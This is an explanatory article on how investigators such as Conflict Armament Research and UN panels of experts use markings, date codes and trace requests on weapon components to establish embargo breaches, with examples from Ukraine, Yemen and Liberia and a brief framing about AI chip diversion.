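# Tracing weapon components by serial number to prove embargo breaches, and whether the method could prove diversion of AI chips

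## What tracing has to prove, and who does it

Weapons tracing means finding out where a recovered weapon, or a part inside one, came from. Investigators read the markings on the item, ask the companies and governments that made or shipped it for their records, and use those records to follow it from one owner to the next. Police forces have long done this with guns from crime scenes. UN investigators and private organisations now do it in wars as well, usually to find out whether somebody broke a ban on supplying one of the sides. A similar question has come up about AI chips, which some governments forbid companies to sell to certain countries.

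### Embargo, export control, diversion

An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons or related goods to a named country or group. The UN Security Council imposes embargoes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and they are legally binding on every member state. They are the most common type of UN sanction, according to the German research institute SWP, which also sees little recent evidence that they work. The embargo on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began in 2015 and has no expiry date, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026).

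Export controls are national or EU laws that require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods abroad. Many of the parts investigators find in missiles are not on any control list. Some of the American electronics in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons belong to a class of low-technology consumer goods called EAR99, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), by the investigative organisation Conflict Armament Research and the export-control specialist David Hayes. An exporter needs a licence for EAR99 goods only if the destination is under embargo, or if the buyer or the intended use is prohibited. EU law has a comparable "catch-all" clause. Both rules work only if the exporter knows, or finds out, what the buyer will do with the goods.

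Diversion is the movement of goods to a user or use other than the one authorised or declared. It only partly overlaps with embargo-breaking. A government that ships its own missiles to an embargoed group breaks the embargo but arguably diverts nothing, since the missiles go where their owner intended. A distributor who buys voltage converters for a washing-machine factory and resells them to a drone maker has diverted them, perhaps without breaching any UN embargo.

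An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of those multiplications at once. Developers link tens of thousands of accelerators to train one large model, so a government that wants to slow a rival's military use of AI can try withholding the chips. The United States has controlled exports of the most capable ones to China for this reason since October 2022, and has revised the rules several times. No UN embargo covers those sales, so a case about a diverted accelerator in China falls under national export law, and there is no UN panel to investigate it.

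### Four marks on one label

Take an invented label on a small voltage converter from an invented company:

TARNBECK VC2405 / LOT 7K331 / D/C 2302 / S/N 00418827

VC2405 is the part number, which identifies the model and is shared by every converter of that design, possibly millions of them. D/C 2302 is the date code, which gives the time of manufacture as the second week of 2023, 9 to 15 January. LOT 7K331 is the lot number, shared by all the converters from one production batch. S/N 00418827 is the serial number, which should belong only to this converter.

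How useful a lot number is depends on how the company sold the batch. If Tarnbeck shipped the whole lot to one distributor, the lot number identifies the first buyer just as well as a serial number would. If Tarnbeck split the lot among forty customers, the investigator has forty candidates. A serial number can tie one object to one line on one invoice, if somebody recorded the number at the time of sale. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* stresses that both kinds of mark make an item traceable only when they are part of a working record system. Many electronic parts have no serial number. When Conflict Armament Research traced a signal relay from a North Korean missile to a manufacturer in the EU, the manufacturer cited the mass production of non-serialised components as one of its difficulties in controlling where its products went.

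### The five claims in an embargo case

To show that somebody broke an embargo, an investigator has to establish five things:

1. what the item is, and whether the ban covers it;
2. who made it;
3. when it was made or moved, relative to the start of the ban;
4. through whose hands it passed;
5. which state or company is responsible.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but a headline can merge them, reporting an American logo on a chip in a Russian missile as an American company arming Russia. To see where the inference fails, suppose the Tarnbeck converter is found in the wreck of a drone launched by a group that has been under embargo since 2015.

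The part number shows that the object is a voltage converter. Whether a converter with many civilian uses counts as "related goods" under the embargo is a legal question that can't be settled from any marking. The drone is plainly a weapon, so the case will usually be about the drone, with the converter as evidence of its age and supply line. But if the group builds its drones locally from imported parts, no finished drone crossed the border, and the investigator still has to determine whether the embargo covers the parts.

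The logo is weak evidence of who made the converter. Many chip companies only design their products and pay a fabrication plant in another country to make them. Brand owners have also confirmed to Conflict Armament Research that some components are counterfeit.

A production date shows only the earliest that a part could have been transferred. A converter made in January 2023 must have reached the group after the 2015 ban. A date code from 2013 would prove very little, because the part could have sat in a warehouse for years and crossed the border in 2020. Conflict Armament Research treats a production date as making the export date probable, not certain.

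The next step is to trace the owners. Tarnbeck's records might show that it legally sold the lot to a Hong Kong distributor in March 2023. That would establish the first link in the ownership chain, but not what happened between the distributor and the wreck. Conflict Armament Research has found that diversion typically happens in this gap, often at the distributor level.

Responsibility is the hardest thing to prove. One third of the components that investigators documented in Russian land-attack missiles and drones between February 2022 and April 2025 had the marks of US-owned companies. But Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that any of the manufacturers had exported such components directly to Russia since the 2022 invasion, or to Iran or North Korea, or that they had known of the military use before the sale. Many of the supply chains it investigated ran through China or Hong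 Kong, and there too it found no evidence that the authorities had known of the transactions or taken part in them. An address on an invoice shows where a company was, but not what its government did. However, UN embargoes generally require states to prevent supply from their territory, so an investigator may be able to show that a state failed in that duty without showing that it sent the goods.

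An older case from Liberia involves all five claims. Small Arms Survey (2009), a yearbook on the arms trade, describes how UN investigators there identified M70 assault rifles by their marks and traced them to the manufacturer. The suppliers had delivered the rifles directly to forces under Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, in breach of the embargo, although the paperwork listed Nigeria as the destination. An investigator who relied on the paperwork alone would have accused the wrong country. In April 2003 the Serbian government reported that it had revoked all the arms-trading licences of the company Temex and ordered Serbian manufacturers to stop working with it.

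### Who can see what, and who has to answer

Manufacturers know the most about the start of the chain. They can read their own codes, look up the first buyer and recognise a fake. They usually don't know who the distributor sold to, and can press it to tell them only by using whatever rights their sales contract gives them or by threatening to end supply.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British investigative organisation founded in 2011, documents weapons in war zones and traces their supply. Its teams work alongside the local forces that hold the material. They photograph every item, record the date and location, and interview the people who control it. CAR does not build cases on social media images, because their origin is often hard to verify and they do not always show the markings needed for a trace (CAR, *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems*, 2022). It stores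 its findings in iTrace, a database of more than a million items. The EU funds iTrace, and *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/612* (Council of the European Union, 2026) approved support for a sixth phase.

CAR can examine only what its hosts let it see. In Ukraine its teams reach only part of the recovered material, so its figures come from a sample that may not be representative. Its funding also requires it to ask a working party of EU governments for approval before it starts substantive work in a new country, according to the Council of the European Union's *iTrace Global Reporting Mechanism on Conventional Arms and Their Ammunition* (2026), and some of those governments export arms themselves.

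CAR also cannot compel governments or companies to answer its trace requests. They respond "entirely at their own discretion", in the words of the same EU document. Between 2015 and 2019 it sent 3,087 requests and received 1,238 formal responses, about 40 per cent, though seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of theirs. Even those willing to answer may lack the records. In 30 per cent of CAR's attempted traces, the records no longer existed, had supposedly expired, or had belonged to a company or state that had since dissolved.

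When a government stays silent, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has to state in print that it "cannot pronounce on the legality of the transfer in question". CAR tries to find the likely point of diversion and the people behind it, but it warns readers not to infer malpractice by manufacturers or other early links in the chain unless CAR clearly alleges it. CAR's work therefore mostly concerns the item, its date and its owners, and CAR is more guarded about blame.

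National forensic institutes are state laboratories that examine evidence for police and prosecutors. The Kyiv Scientific Research Institute of Forensic Expertise, for example, examines the remains of missiles that hit Ukraine. Such an institute can keep the wreckage, take it apart and test its materials, while a visiting team may have only an afternoon to photograph it. The prosecutors it serves can compel witnesses and companies at home, but abroad they depend on other states' willingness to help, and the state whose help they need most may be the one under suspicion. An institute in a country at war also works for one of the parties, so outsiders have good reason to want to inspect the same debris.

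### UN panels of experts

A panel of experts is a team of independent consultants whom the UN recruits to monitor one set of sanctions. They investigate, do fieldwork and report cases of non-compliance to a sanctions committee, according to Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions actors and bodies*. The committee consists of diplomats. *Due Process of Law in the Fact Finding work* (Ricart, 2008) begins its history of such bodies in September 1995, when the Security Council set up a commission of inquiry into violations of the arms embargo on Rwanda.

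The Secretary-General appoints the members after the committee has considered candidates from the UN's political department. This process can leave a panel late and short of experts. In 2025 the committee received five names for the Yemen panel, but the Secretary-General appointed only four of them, and they started work three and a half months after the previous mandate had run out. The panel had no arms expert, so its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) contains no detailed analysis of arms, even though an arms embargo is central to the sanctions regime. The arms expert took up the post on 3 October 2025, a month after the panel had handed its report to the committee. Mandates are also short. The Council's latest renewal, in November 2026, runs to 15 December 2027 and asks for six members instead of four, Xinhua reports.

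A panel's letters carry the Security Council's name, but it has little other power. It cannot search premises or summon witnesses, though it can report a refusal to the committee if the refusal seems grave enough. Small Arms Survey (2009) described a lack of cooperation by manufacturers and states as the norm when investigators tried to trace weapons from conflicts, and the Yemen panel's correspondence suggests that not much has changed. The panel sent 87 letters for its 2025 report, and 55 of them (63 per cent) had received no reply by the cut-off date. All three companies on the list answered. Iran and Russia each answered both of their letters and France answered neither of its two, so a reply rate is evidently a poor measure of candour. The panel also had no access to Houthi territory.

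A panel can declare a state in breach of an embargo, which CAR generally does not do. In its latest report, the panel on Libya found that Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye had violated the embargo there, and it held three people personally responsible, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). Such a finding goes to a committee and is not itself a judgment. The committee decides by consensus, so a single member can block any action on it.

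Panels commonly take their standards of evidence from a 2006 report by a Security Council working group on sanctions, S/2006/997. The report's formal status is modest, since the Council's *Resolution 1732* (2006) took note of its best practices "with interest" and asked the Council's subsidiary bodies to take note as well. The Yemen panel has adopted these practices. It lists transparency, objectivity, documentary evidence, corroboration from independent and verifiable sources, and an opportunity for the accused to reply, which the panel may withhold if, for example, a warning would let somebody move assets or would endanger a source.

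None of that sets a threshold of proof. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen speaks of the "highest achievable standard of proof", and what a panel can achieve depends on who lets it in and who answers its inquiries. It spells out a test only for violations of humanitarian and human rights law, not for arms transfers, and that test is muddled. The panel requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that events happened as described, then in the next sentence calls the standard "beyond a reasonable doubt". Lawyers use the first phrase for opening an investigation and the second for convicting a defendant. The panel seeks consensus but can adopt conclusions by majority, and it requires unanimity only to recommend that the committee put a person or group on the sanctions list.

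A 2018 commentary in PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, blamed almost all of the panels' lapses in method and evidence on pressure from the Security Council's five permanent members. It cited the panel on South Sudan, whose reports regularly failed to mention in their methodology that the country was not under an arms embargo at the time.

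## Documenting a recovered weapon and dating it from its markings

A panel of experts can make a case about a weapon only if someone examined it before the wreckage rusted, was scrapped or disappeared into an army store. Examiners follow a fairly fixed order, because moving or opening an object can permanently destroy information.

### Getting access and making the record

An army, a police force or a prosecutor usually holds the recovered weapon, so investigators begin by asking to see it. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) got access for *Weapons of the War in Ukraine* (2021) through the Security Service of Ukraine, the country's domestic intelligence agency. Between September 2018 and October 2020, CAR teams documented 43 weapons and 4,890 pieces of ammunition held by eight Ukrainian institutions. Ukrainian forces had taken them from separatist formations in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions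 between 2014 and 2019. Some had therefore been in storage for years, and the accompanying information did not always include a precise date or place of recovery.

Investigators can also get access to a weapon quickly. Krystyna Kimachuk of Conflict Armament Research (CAR) began calling contacts in the Ukrainian military when an unusual missile, later identified as North Korean, hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. Within a week she had the debris laid out in a secure building in Kyiv, according to the BBC's *North Korean weapons are killing Ukrainians. The implications are far bigger* (2024). For comparison, CAR also photographed a steering unit from a Russian Iskander ballistic missile. It examined that unit 22 months after its recovery in March 2022, going by the dates in CAR's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024).

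Investigators can seldom take the objects away. According to hromadske's *Physical evidence of war crimes and aesthetic accessories*, the authorities in Kharkiv keep more than 1,000 remnants of munitions as material evidence of war crimes, on a site of about 10,000 square metres. *Gathering Arms and Ammunition Data in the Field*, a Small Arms Survey handbook chapter for researchers, calls physical samples perhaps the ideal standard of evidence, but says that safety, law and local officials often prevent researchers from collecting them. Investigators then have to rely on photographs and notes.

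The chapter advises investigators to treat every gun as loaded and leave unexploded munitions alone. They should photograph the whole room or site before moving anything, then each item from both sides, then every mark in close-up, with and without a ruler in the frame. They should also write the marks down, since some pictures will turn out blurred. Police may have several days at a crime scene, but a researcher in a war may have only minutes and should first photograph the weapon from the side and the marks on both sides of its main body.

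Conflict Armament Research (CAR) photographs weapons and their components in place. For debris that soldiers have moved across the country, "in place" can only mean the position of each part inside the weapon. CAR's *Field Work* explains that the organization dates and geo-references the site where it documents a weapon. This may not be where the weapon was found. If a missile lands in Kharkiv and a team photographs it in Kyiv, the recorded coordinates will be in Kyiv. The time and place of the impact come from the people who collected the pieces.

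Interviews with the holders are therefore part of the evidence. Small Arms Survey suggests asking them how, where and when they got the weapon, how common the type is, and whether they know of supplies from other countries. Holders may lie or say nothing because they take the visitor for a spy, because a foreign government armed them secretly, or because the weapon breaches a ceasefire they signed. It helps that investigators seldom need to record the name of the person carrying a rifle. CAR does no undercover work, and its sources know how it will use what they provide.

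A rifle's marks are on the outside, but the informative marks in a missile or drone are mostly on the electronics, so the team has to take the modules apart. Kimachuk photographed everything in the Kharkiv debris, down to the screws and chips smaller than a fingernail. Recording which module each part came from also helps. In one Russian Kh-69 cruise missile, investigators counted 71 voltage converters, some in the infrared sensor and some in the satellite-navigation module. A recent part soldered into a sealed navigation unit is better evidence of when the missile was built than a loose part from the bottom of a crate.

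An investigator who copied only the serial number, even from a rifle, would miss useful evidence. Factories often number several main parts of a weapon, and on most of the small arms in CAR's 2018–2020 sample these numbers matched. The guns had evidently not been rebuilt from mixed spares, which CAR took as a sign of a short route from the factory or military store to the fighters. Three weapons also had people's names taped to them, and one of those labels included the weapon's serial number. The labels suggest that somebody was trying to keep an inventory, which an investigator could not have learned from the factory.

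Evidence custody, the record of who held and handled an item after its recovery, connects the photograph to the weapon. The handbook recommends recording the time, date and place of collection and a description of the item, and using a form that both people sign at every handover. It also recommends keeping three copies of the images and leaving the originals unedited. Prosecutors need a stricter record than researchers do. CAR's cases involve two records, because the Ukrainian side keeps the object while CAR keeps the photographs, notes and correspondence in encrypted storage. CAR cannot repair a gap in the Ukrainian record. For example, if a soldier has put a circuit board from one missile into a box with parts of another, CAR's photographs will contain the same mistake.

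### What goes into iTrace, and what stays out of print

CAR enters the results in its iTrace database. The underlying software, DFuze, originated in the British police's national bomb data centre and lets investigators compare the construction of bombs found in different places. *Tracking the illicit traffic in weapons* (Lewis, 2016) describes how CAR adapted it to match weapons by technical features, by batch and serial numbers, or by similar transfer histories. Such matches can help even when the sales records are gone. CAR matched portable anti-aircraft missiles, seized as far apart as Lebanon and Mali, to batches its teams had seen at one depot in the Fezzan, in south-western Libya. The match suggested that missiles were being diverted from that depot, but it could not identify who took them.

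Conflict Armament Research (CAR) puts each iTrace entry through several checks before publishing it. Analysts look for inconsistencies, and where necessary CAR sends a trace request, a formal question about who received the item. Governments get 28 days to object. CAR evaluates the objections itself and may repeat the earlier steps. After publication, anybody involved can contest a case, which may be hidden until CAR has settled the dispute. The public part of iTrace is therefore smaller than what CAR has documented, and a weapon's absence from it is weak evidence that nobody has found one.

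CAR uses pictures from social media only as background, partly because their origin is hard to check. Defense One's *This Site Tracks the Guns Going Into Syria* (2014) reports that CAR's head, James Bevan, thinks paying Syrians and Iraqis to photograph weapons would be cheaper and safer than sending foreign investigators, but would make the database lose its credibility. Payment would presumably attract staged and recycled photographs along with real ones.

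Such images can still provide a lead. Small Arms Survey describes a case from October 2012, when the armed wing of Palestinian Islamic Jihad paraded in Gaza with two kinds of rifle that nobody had documented there before, the Belgian F2000 and a Russian Kalashnikov. Analysts at Armament Research Services, a consultancy, identified the Kalashnikov as an AK-103 from the curve of its magazine, but the pictures did not show the marks needed to tell which variant it was. The analysts then obtained photographs of rifles in Libya whose serial numbers matched authorised exports to the Libyan government. A black-market dealer in Misrata, Libya, told them about sending such rifles to Gaza. The conclusion that the Gaza rifles came from Libya is convincing, but it rests on the rarity of the combination and the dealer's word, because the serial numbers belonged to other guns.

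CAR also withholds some of the marks it has copied. It obscures the last digits of missile production codes, which would identify the individual missile, and removes unique marks from pictures of components. The captions give only its "tracing methodology" as the reason. Two likely reasons are that a middleman who saw a serial number in print could get rid of the invoice before the trace request arrived, and that a forger could copy a genuine number onto a different item. CAR does not name manufacturers until it has sent formal requests, and sometimes not even then. A spokesperson told CNN that it would rather work with the companies to stop the diversion than shame them.

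This makes it hard for outsiders to repeat a trace from the published material. They have to trust CAR, or persuade it to show them the file. The 2021 report on Ukraine was an exception, and printed the full serial numbers of rifles and pistols.

### The dating rule

Nobody can install a part before a factory has made it. The newest component in a weapon therefore gives the earliest possible date of assembly, and the day of recovery gives the latest. In symbols, if part number *i* was made no earlier than day *aᵢ*, and somebody recovered the weapon on day *R*, then the date of assembly *T* lies in the range

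max(*aᵢ*) ≤ *T* ≤ *R*.

A date code usually covers a week, a month or a year, and the cautious choice for *aᵢ* is the first day of that period. If a drone contains parts from 2009, 2013 and the second week of 2023, the newest part sets the lower limit. The drone was finished no earlier than 9 January 2023, however many older parts it contains.

The newest date code on the surviving parts still gives a valid earliest assembly date when other parts are missing. A lost part might have been newer, which would make the true earliest date later, but no lost part could make it earlier. Space War reports that only half of the components in the North Korean missile from Kharkiv had identifiable date codes, and CAR could still conclude that the missile was not assembled before March 2023.

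However, the inference can depend on one chip, and a misread digit, a false code or a replacement part would give the wrong date. A drone built to crash into its target is unlikely to have been repaired, but a cruise missile that spent ten years in a depot may well have had a board changed. Several recent parts in separate modules are much stronger evidence of a recent build than one.

If the earliest date a weapon could have been made is after the embargo began, the group cannot have owned it before the ban. The date does not show who transferred the weapon.

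CAR's earlier work in eastern Ukraine used a similar cut-off, the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. Factories in what is now Russia had made 41 of the 43 weapons. Ten of the 43, including a heavy ASVK rifle from 2013, were made after Ukrainian independence, so they could not have been Soviet stock left behind in Ukraine, though they could have been bought, stolen or captured. The cut-off could not show whether a Makarov pistol made at the Izhmash factory in 1984 had reached the separatists from Russia or from Ukrainian stock. In response to CAR's trace request, the Ukrainian authorities said the pistol had belonged to their armed forces, who lost it when separatists attacked a command post in April 2014.

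### A drone 97 to 103 days after the factory

On 22 April 2023, Ukrainian security forces in the east of the country recovered a Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. A team from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined it ten days later, according to the organisation's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023). The drone's air-data unit, which measures airspeed and altitude, contained an ordinary voltage converter whose markings identified its maker, a company based in China, and its week of production, 9 to 15 January 2023.

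22 April is 97 days after 15 January and 103 days after 9 January. In that time the converter left the factory, reached the drone's builders, was installed in a drone, travelled to the front and came down in Ukraine. CAR and Hayes write that it was in the drone within three months of manufacture. That is very probably true, because the drone also needed time to reach Ukraine and fly, but the dates alone show only that the converter was installed less than 103 days after it was made.

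This was the first component CAR had seen that was made after Russia began using Iranian drones in Ukraine in autumn 2022, so the drone could not have come from a stockpile that predated the first deliveries. Somebody was still building Shaheds and quickly obtaining newly made foreign parts for them. The date cannot establish where the drone was assembled. CAR identified this drone as Iranian-made, but in July 2023 it examined two drones of the same pattern and concluded from their design and components that Russia had started to produce its own version. If a drone of uncertain type had contained the same converter, the date code would have been consistent with assembly in either country.

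### Cruise missiles with a date of their own

Some weapons have a production mark for the whole missile, so investigators do not have to infer its age from its parts. The Kh-101, a Russian air-launched cruise missile, has a 13-digit code, and Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has inferred how to read the production date from it. Russia fired a large salvo at Ukraine on 23 November 2022, and two days later a CAR team that had been in Kyiv during the attack documented the remains of two Kh-101s. The team also examined two from earlier strikes that year. The production periods below come from CAR's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022), and the ages are calculated from them.

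| Production period in the code | Strike on Kyiv | Age when used |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2018 | June 2022 | about 4 years |
| October–December 2019 | 10 October 2022 | 2 years 9 months to 3 years |
| July–September 2022 | 23 November 2022 | 54 to 145 days |
| October–November 2022 | 23 November 2022 | at most 53 days |

CAR's summary describes the two missiles from November as almost certainly "manufactured at most two months prior to their use". That holds for the last missile in the table, but the other could have been almost five months old. Elsewhere, the dispatch states more carefully that Russia made them two months before at the latest.

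In November 2023 CAR examined seven more Kh-101s, from attacks between November 2022 and September 2023. Three had reached their targets within two months of production and another three within three months. CAR counted these intervals from the earliest date each code allowed, so the true intervals may be shorter.

If CAR has read the codes correctly, they are good evidence that Russia was still making Kh-101s after months of sanctions. The short intervals between production and firing are harder to interpret. CAR suggested in 2022 that firing such new missiles might indicate low stocks, and a year later it considered strain on production and parts supply a likely explanation. CAR may be right, but an air force with ample stocks could also choose to fire its newest missiles first. Knowing how many older missiles were left would help distinguish between these possibilities, but that can't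 be determined from the markings on fired missiles.

### A missile with more and more Russian parts?

Ukrainian security forces recovered a Kh-69, another air-launched cruise missile, on 28 August 2024 after an attack near Kyiv. CAR found almost 800 intact components in it. Marks on the missile itself indicated that it was produced between April and June 2024. Several Russian and Belarusian components dated from the months just before, which is consistent with that production period.

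CAR and Hayes then sorted 466 of the components by year and country of manufacture. The Russian share was 29 per cent of those made in 2021, 90 per cent of those made in 2023 and 94 per cent of those made in 2024. Russian components appear to have rapidly replaced foreign electronics after the invasion.

It is less dramatic given that Russian parts still made up slightly less than half of the 466 components. Russian parts from 2023 alone were 45 per cent of the sample, which leaves only about two dozen from all other years combined, so the figure for 2024 must rest on a couple of dozen components at most.

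The shares are also calculated separately for each production year, so a high Russian share among the newest parts doesn't prove that Russian parts replaced foreign ones. If a factory bought a ten-year supply of foreign processors in 2019 but received simple transistors from a Russian plant every month, the newest parts in every missile it built would be almost entirely Russian, even if it had replaced no foreign parts. The Kh-69 gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the Russian share differed greatly by type of part. Of the 39 power transistors from its computer and thermal camera, 30 were Russian, compared with 20 of the 71 voltage converters. Comparing the same part in an older and a newer Kh-69 would be a better test of substitution. CAR had documented three of these missiles by April 2025, but the figures by year come from one.

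The percentages support the narrower claim that the people who built this missile in 2024 used few recently made foreign parts. Sanctions may be the reason, or the builders may have been using up parts imported in earlier years.

### What the surviving wreckage can support

Since February 2022 CAR has documented well over 12,000 components from missiles, drones and other advanced weapons in Ukraine, but they come from far fewer weapons. CAR's list of ballistic and cruise missiles up to April 2025 totals 64, including 18 Kh-101s. Its detailed analysis of Shahed-type drones covers 20 from 2022 to 2024. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimates that one Russian factory built at least 4,700 such drones in the first eight months of 2024 alone.

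The recovered weapons are not a random sample. A missile that explodes as intended leaves less to examine than one that air defences shot down or that failed in flight, so the sample probably overrepresents failures. If poor components cause some of those failures, it overrepresents poor components too. Fire also destroys some marks and leaves others. The Ukrainian holders decide what to show, and they have a motive to display Western chips, which strengthen the case for tighter sanctions, and to keep quiet about new Russian weapons they are still studying. Outsiders cannot measure how much either motive affects the sample.

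Small Arms Survey's *Ammo tracing kit Protocols* (2021) notes that the circumstances of collection limit what anyone can deduce from tracing data. In Ukraine, these limits severely restrict some claims but hardly affect others. One genuine converter from January 2023 in a drone from April 2023 proves that at least one new part reached a drone. The way items were selected for examination cannot make that false, although a fake marking or a mix-up in custody could. The same is true of the conclusion that Russia was making Kh-101s in the autumn of 2022.

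Comparisons between types of weapon need more care, but some hold even under pessimistic assumptions about unidentified parts. In a sample of 3,211 components, 36.2 per cent of those from Russian missiles were Russian, against 7.4 per cent of those from Russian drones. CAR could not establish the origin of another 24.9 per cent of the drone parts. Even if all of those were Russian, the drone share would rise only to 32.3 per cent, still below the missile share. A biased choice of wreckage could still explain the difference, though the bias would have to be rather unusual.

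Percentages for the whole arsenal are less certain. Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 components in the 20 Shahed-type drones, and all but 15 were foreign to both Russia and Iran. Such a large majority is unlikely to be due to which drones happened to survive. But drones from one production line contain much the same boards, so the components are not independent observations. It is reasonable to conclude that these drones depended heavily on foreign electronics during those years, but not that 99 per cent of the parts in all of Russia's drones are foreign.

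The sample is least reliable as evidence that something did not happen. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) lists the Iskander as first documented in January 2024 because that is when it gained access to one, but the missile entered service in 2006 and Ukraine had recovered at least one in March 2022. When CAR reported on Russian weapons in September 2022, the newest parts it mentioned dated from 2021. This did not show that the invasion had cut off Russia's supply. CAR's *Ukraine*, an index of its dispatches, dates the first discovery of components made after the invasion to March 2023. A new part takes months to get from a factory into a missile, which then has to be fired, recovered and made available for an investigator to open.

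## Following a component from its manufacturer to its last known holder

A date code gives the week in which a factory made a part. Investigators need sales records to find out where the part went next. They write to the manufacturer, then to the buyer it names, then to that company's customer, and stop when somebody refuses to answer or has kept no record. The last known holder is the last company or person that records show owned the part. For the electronics in missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine, this is often a trading company in China or Hong Kong, and nobody has produced a record of how the part got from there to the weapons factory.

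### What a trace request asks for

The marks on an item identify the governments or companies that can help reconstruct its history, and so determine who receives the request (Small Arms Survey, 2006). For a rifle, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) usually writes to the government of the country that made it, through its UN mission in New York. For a microchip, CAR writes to the company whose brand is on the package.

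WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing* reports how Damien Spleeters of CAR described a trace request to a committee that advises the US Commerce Department on export rules. CAR sends the manufacturer all the markings, all the photographs and whatever it knows about the circumstances. It then asks who first received the item from the manufacturer, as CAR's head, James Bevan, explains in HuffPost UK's *This British Company Has Tracked Half A Million Illegal Weapons Fuelling Conflicts*. CAR ultimately wants to know when and where the item left authorised hands, and how the unauthorised user got it. Manufacturers can rarely answer that, but they can often look up the first buyer.

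Several kinds of record may help, and each proves something different. A production log connects the marks on a component to a batch and a date. An invoice shows who agreed to pay, and a delivery record shows where the shipment went, which may be a freight company's warehouse rather than the buyer's. An end-user statement shows only what the buyer said about who would use the goods.

CAR gives a company 28 days to reply, then agrees with it on how to use the information. CAR summarizes the company's answers and allows another 28 days for corrections. If four companies in a chain each took the full 28 days to reply, collecting their replies would take CAR 112 days, and no company is obliged to meet the deadline. Some companies help only if CAR doesn't publish their distributors' names, which may be why its published supply chains contain labels like "Hong Kong distributor A".

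The next request depends on the reply. Conflict Armament Research calls a reply "expansive" if it gives everything asked for or more, "permissive" if it gives enough to continue the investigation, and "dissuasive" if it gives nothing usable. Most of the 1,238 replies it received between 2015 and 2019 were permissive, but only 26 per cent of those led to a request to someone further along the chain.

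### One sale or forty buyers

Suppose the invented company Tarnbeck scanned the serial number of a voltage converter, 00418827, when it left the warehouse. The number leads to a single invoice, which gives the customer and the date. But the customer is a distributor, and if it records only quantities ("500 converters, 3 May"), the serial number can't identify the next buyer. The investigator then has to ask for a list of everyone who bought that model from the distributor after the delivery date.

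With a lot number, the list of possible sources comes one step earlier, because Tarnbeck split lot 7K331 among forty customers. If the investigator knows nothing else, a customer that took 30,000 of the lot's 50,000 converters has a 60 per cent probability of being the source, but that is a poor basis for an accusation.

A second part from the same drone can help narrow down the supplier. If one company supplied both parts, it must be on both lists of buyers, and perhaps only three companies are. But a drone factory may well buy from several traders, so the two parts may have different suppliers. Appearing on both lists is also much stronger evidence that a company supplied the parts if it is a small trader than if it is a large distributor. Assuming purchases from the two lots are independent, a distributor that buys from 90 per cent of all lots has an 81 per cent chance of being on both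 lists by coincidence, while a trader that buys from 2 per cent has a 1 in 2,500 chance. Even so, in a market with 2,500 such traders, an investigator should expect one of them to be on both lists by coincidence.

Ukraine's government has started to emphasise serial numbers for this reason. In July 2026, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the presidential commissioner for sanctions policy, said Ukraine had given partner governments hundreds of them (President of Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers*, 2026). Those governments can compel companies on their own territory to disclose their records, which CAR cannot. Vlasiuk says Ukraine's work with foreign police and manufacturers is why a Dutch company's components no longer appear in Shahed drones. That is possible, but the drone makers could also have redesigned a circuit board or switched to another brand.

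### How states trace a rifle

States have had an agreed procedure for tracing complete small arms since 8 December 2005, when the UN General Assembly adopted the *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace*, usually called the International Tracing Instrument. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. States undertake to have every new weapon uniquely marked, normally with the manufacturer's name, the country and a serial number, and to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and import and export records for at least 20. When a company closes, its records should go to the state.

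A trace starts when a state finds a weapon on its territory that it considers illicit. A transfer in breach of a Security Council arms embargo is one of the recognised grounds for considering a weapon illicit. The state writes to the country of manufacture or import, explains its grounds, describes the weapon's marks, type and calibre, and says how it will use the information. The other state should acknowledge the request "within a reasonable time" and send all the relevant information it has. If the reply shows that the weapon went to a second country, the tracing state writes to that country next.

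The Instrument sets no deadline in days for a state's answer. A state may also delay, shorten or refuse its answer to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security, though it must give its reasons. A government that had secretly armed the group in question would presumably cite national security to avoid answering fully or promptly.

An import mark could shorten the search by letting an investigator start with the country that last imported the weapon instead of with the factory. But states agreed to require import marks only "to the extent possible". Small Arms Survey called the lack of a mandatory rule a crucial weakness, since many traces start at the import. *The International Tracing Instrument*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists identification and marking among the problems that persisted after a decade or so of practice.

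Old weapons are also hard to trace. Conflict Armament Research established the date of manufacture of 2,578 recovered weapons and found that 64 per cent were more than 30 years old and 71 per cent more than 20. A state could therefore have kept every record for the agreed minimum period and still have no record left to send.

The procedure hardly helps with missiles and drones. It covers weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, including portable anti-aircraft missile launchers and mortars below 100 millimetres. It doesn't cover ballistic missiles or electronic components such as voltage converters, and only states can send requests under it. CAR therefore depends on voluntary answers from companies when it traces electronics. These traces can have one advantage over tracing a Kalashnikov from 1975, because a converter may be only a few months old and the person who sold it may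 still work at the company.

### Fifteen hundred requests

Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR sent more than 1,500 trace requests to the manufacturers of parts found in Russian, Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones in Ukraine. CAR and Hayes do not give a reply rate. The 40 per cent reply rate from 2015 to 2019 is a poor guide to how often manufacturers reply, because 1,933 of the 3,087 requests in that period went to governments.

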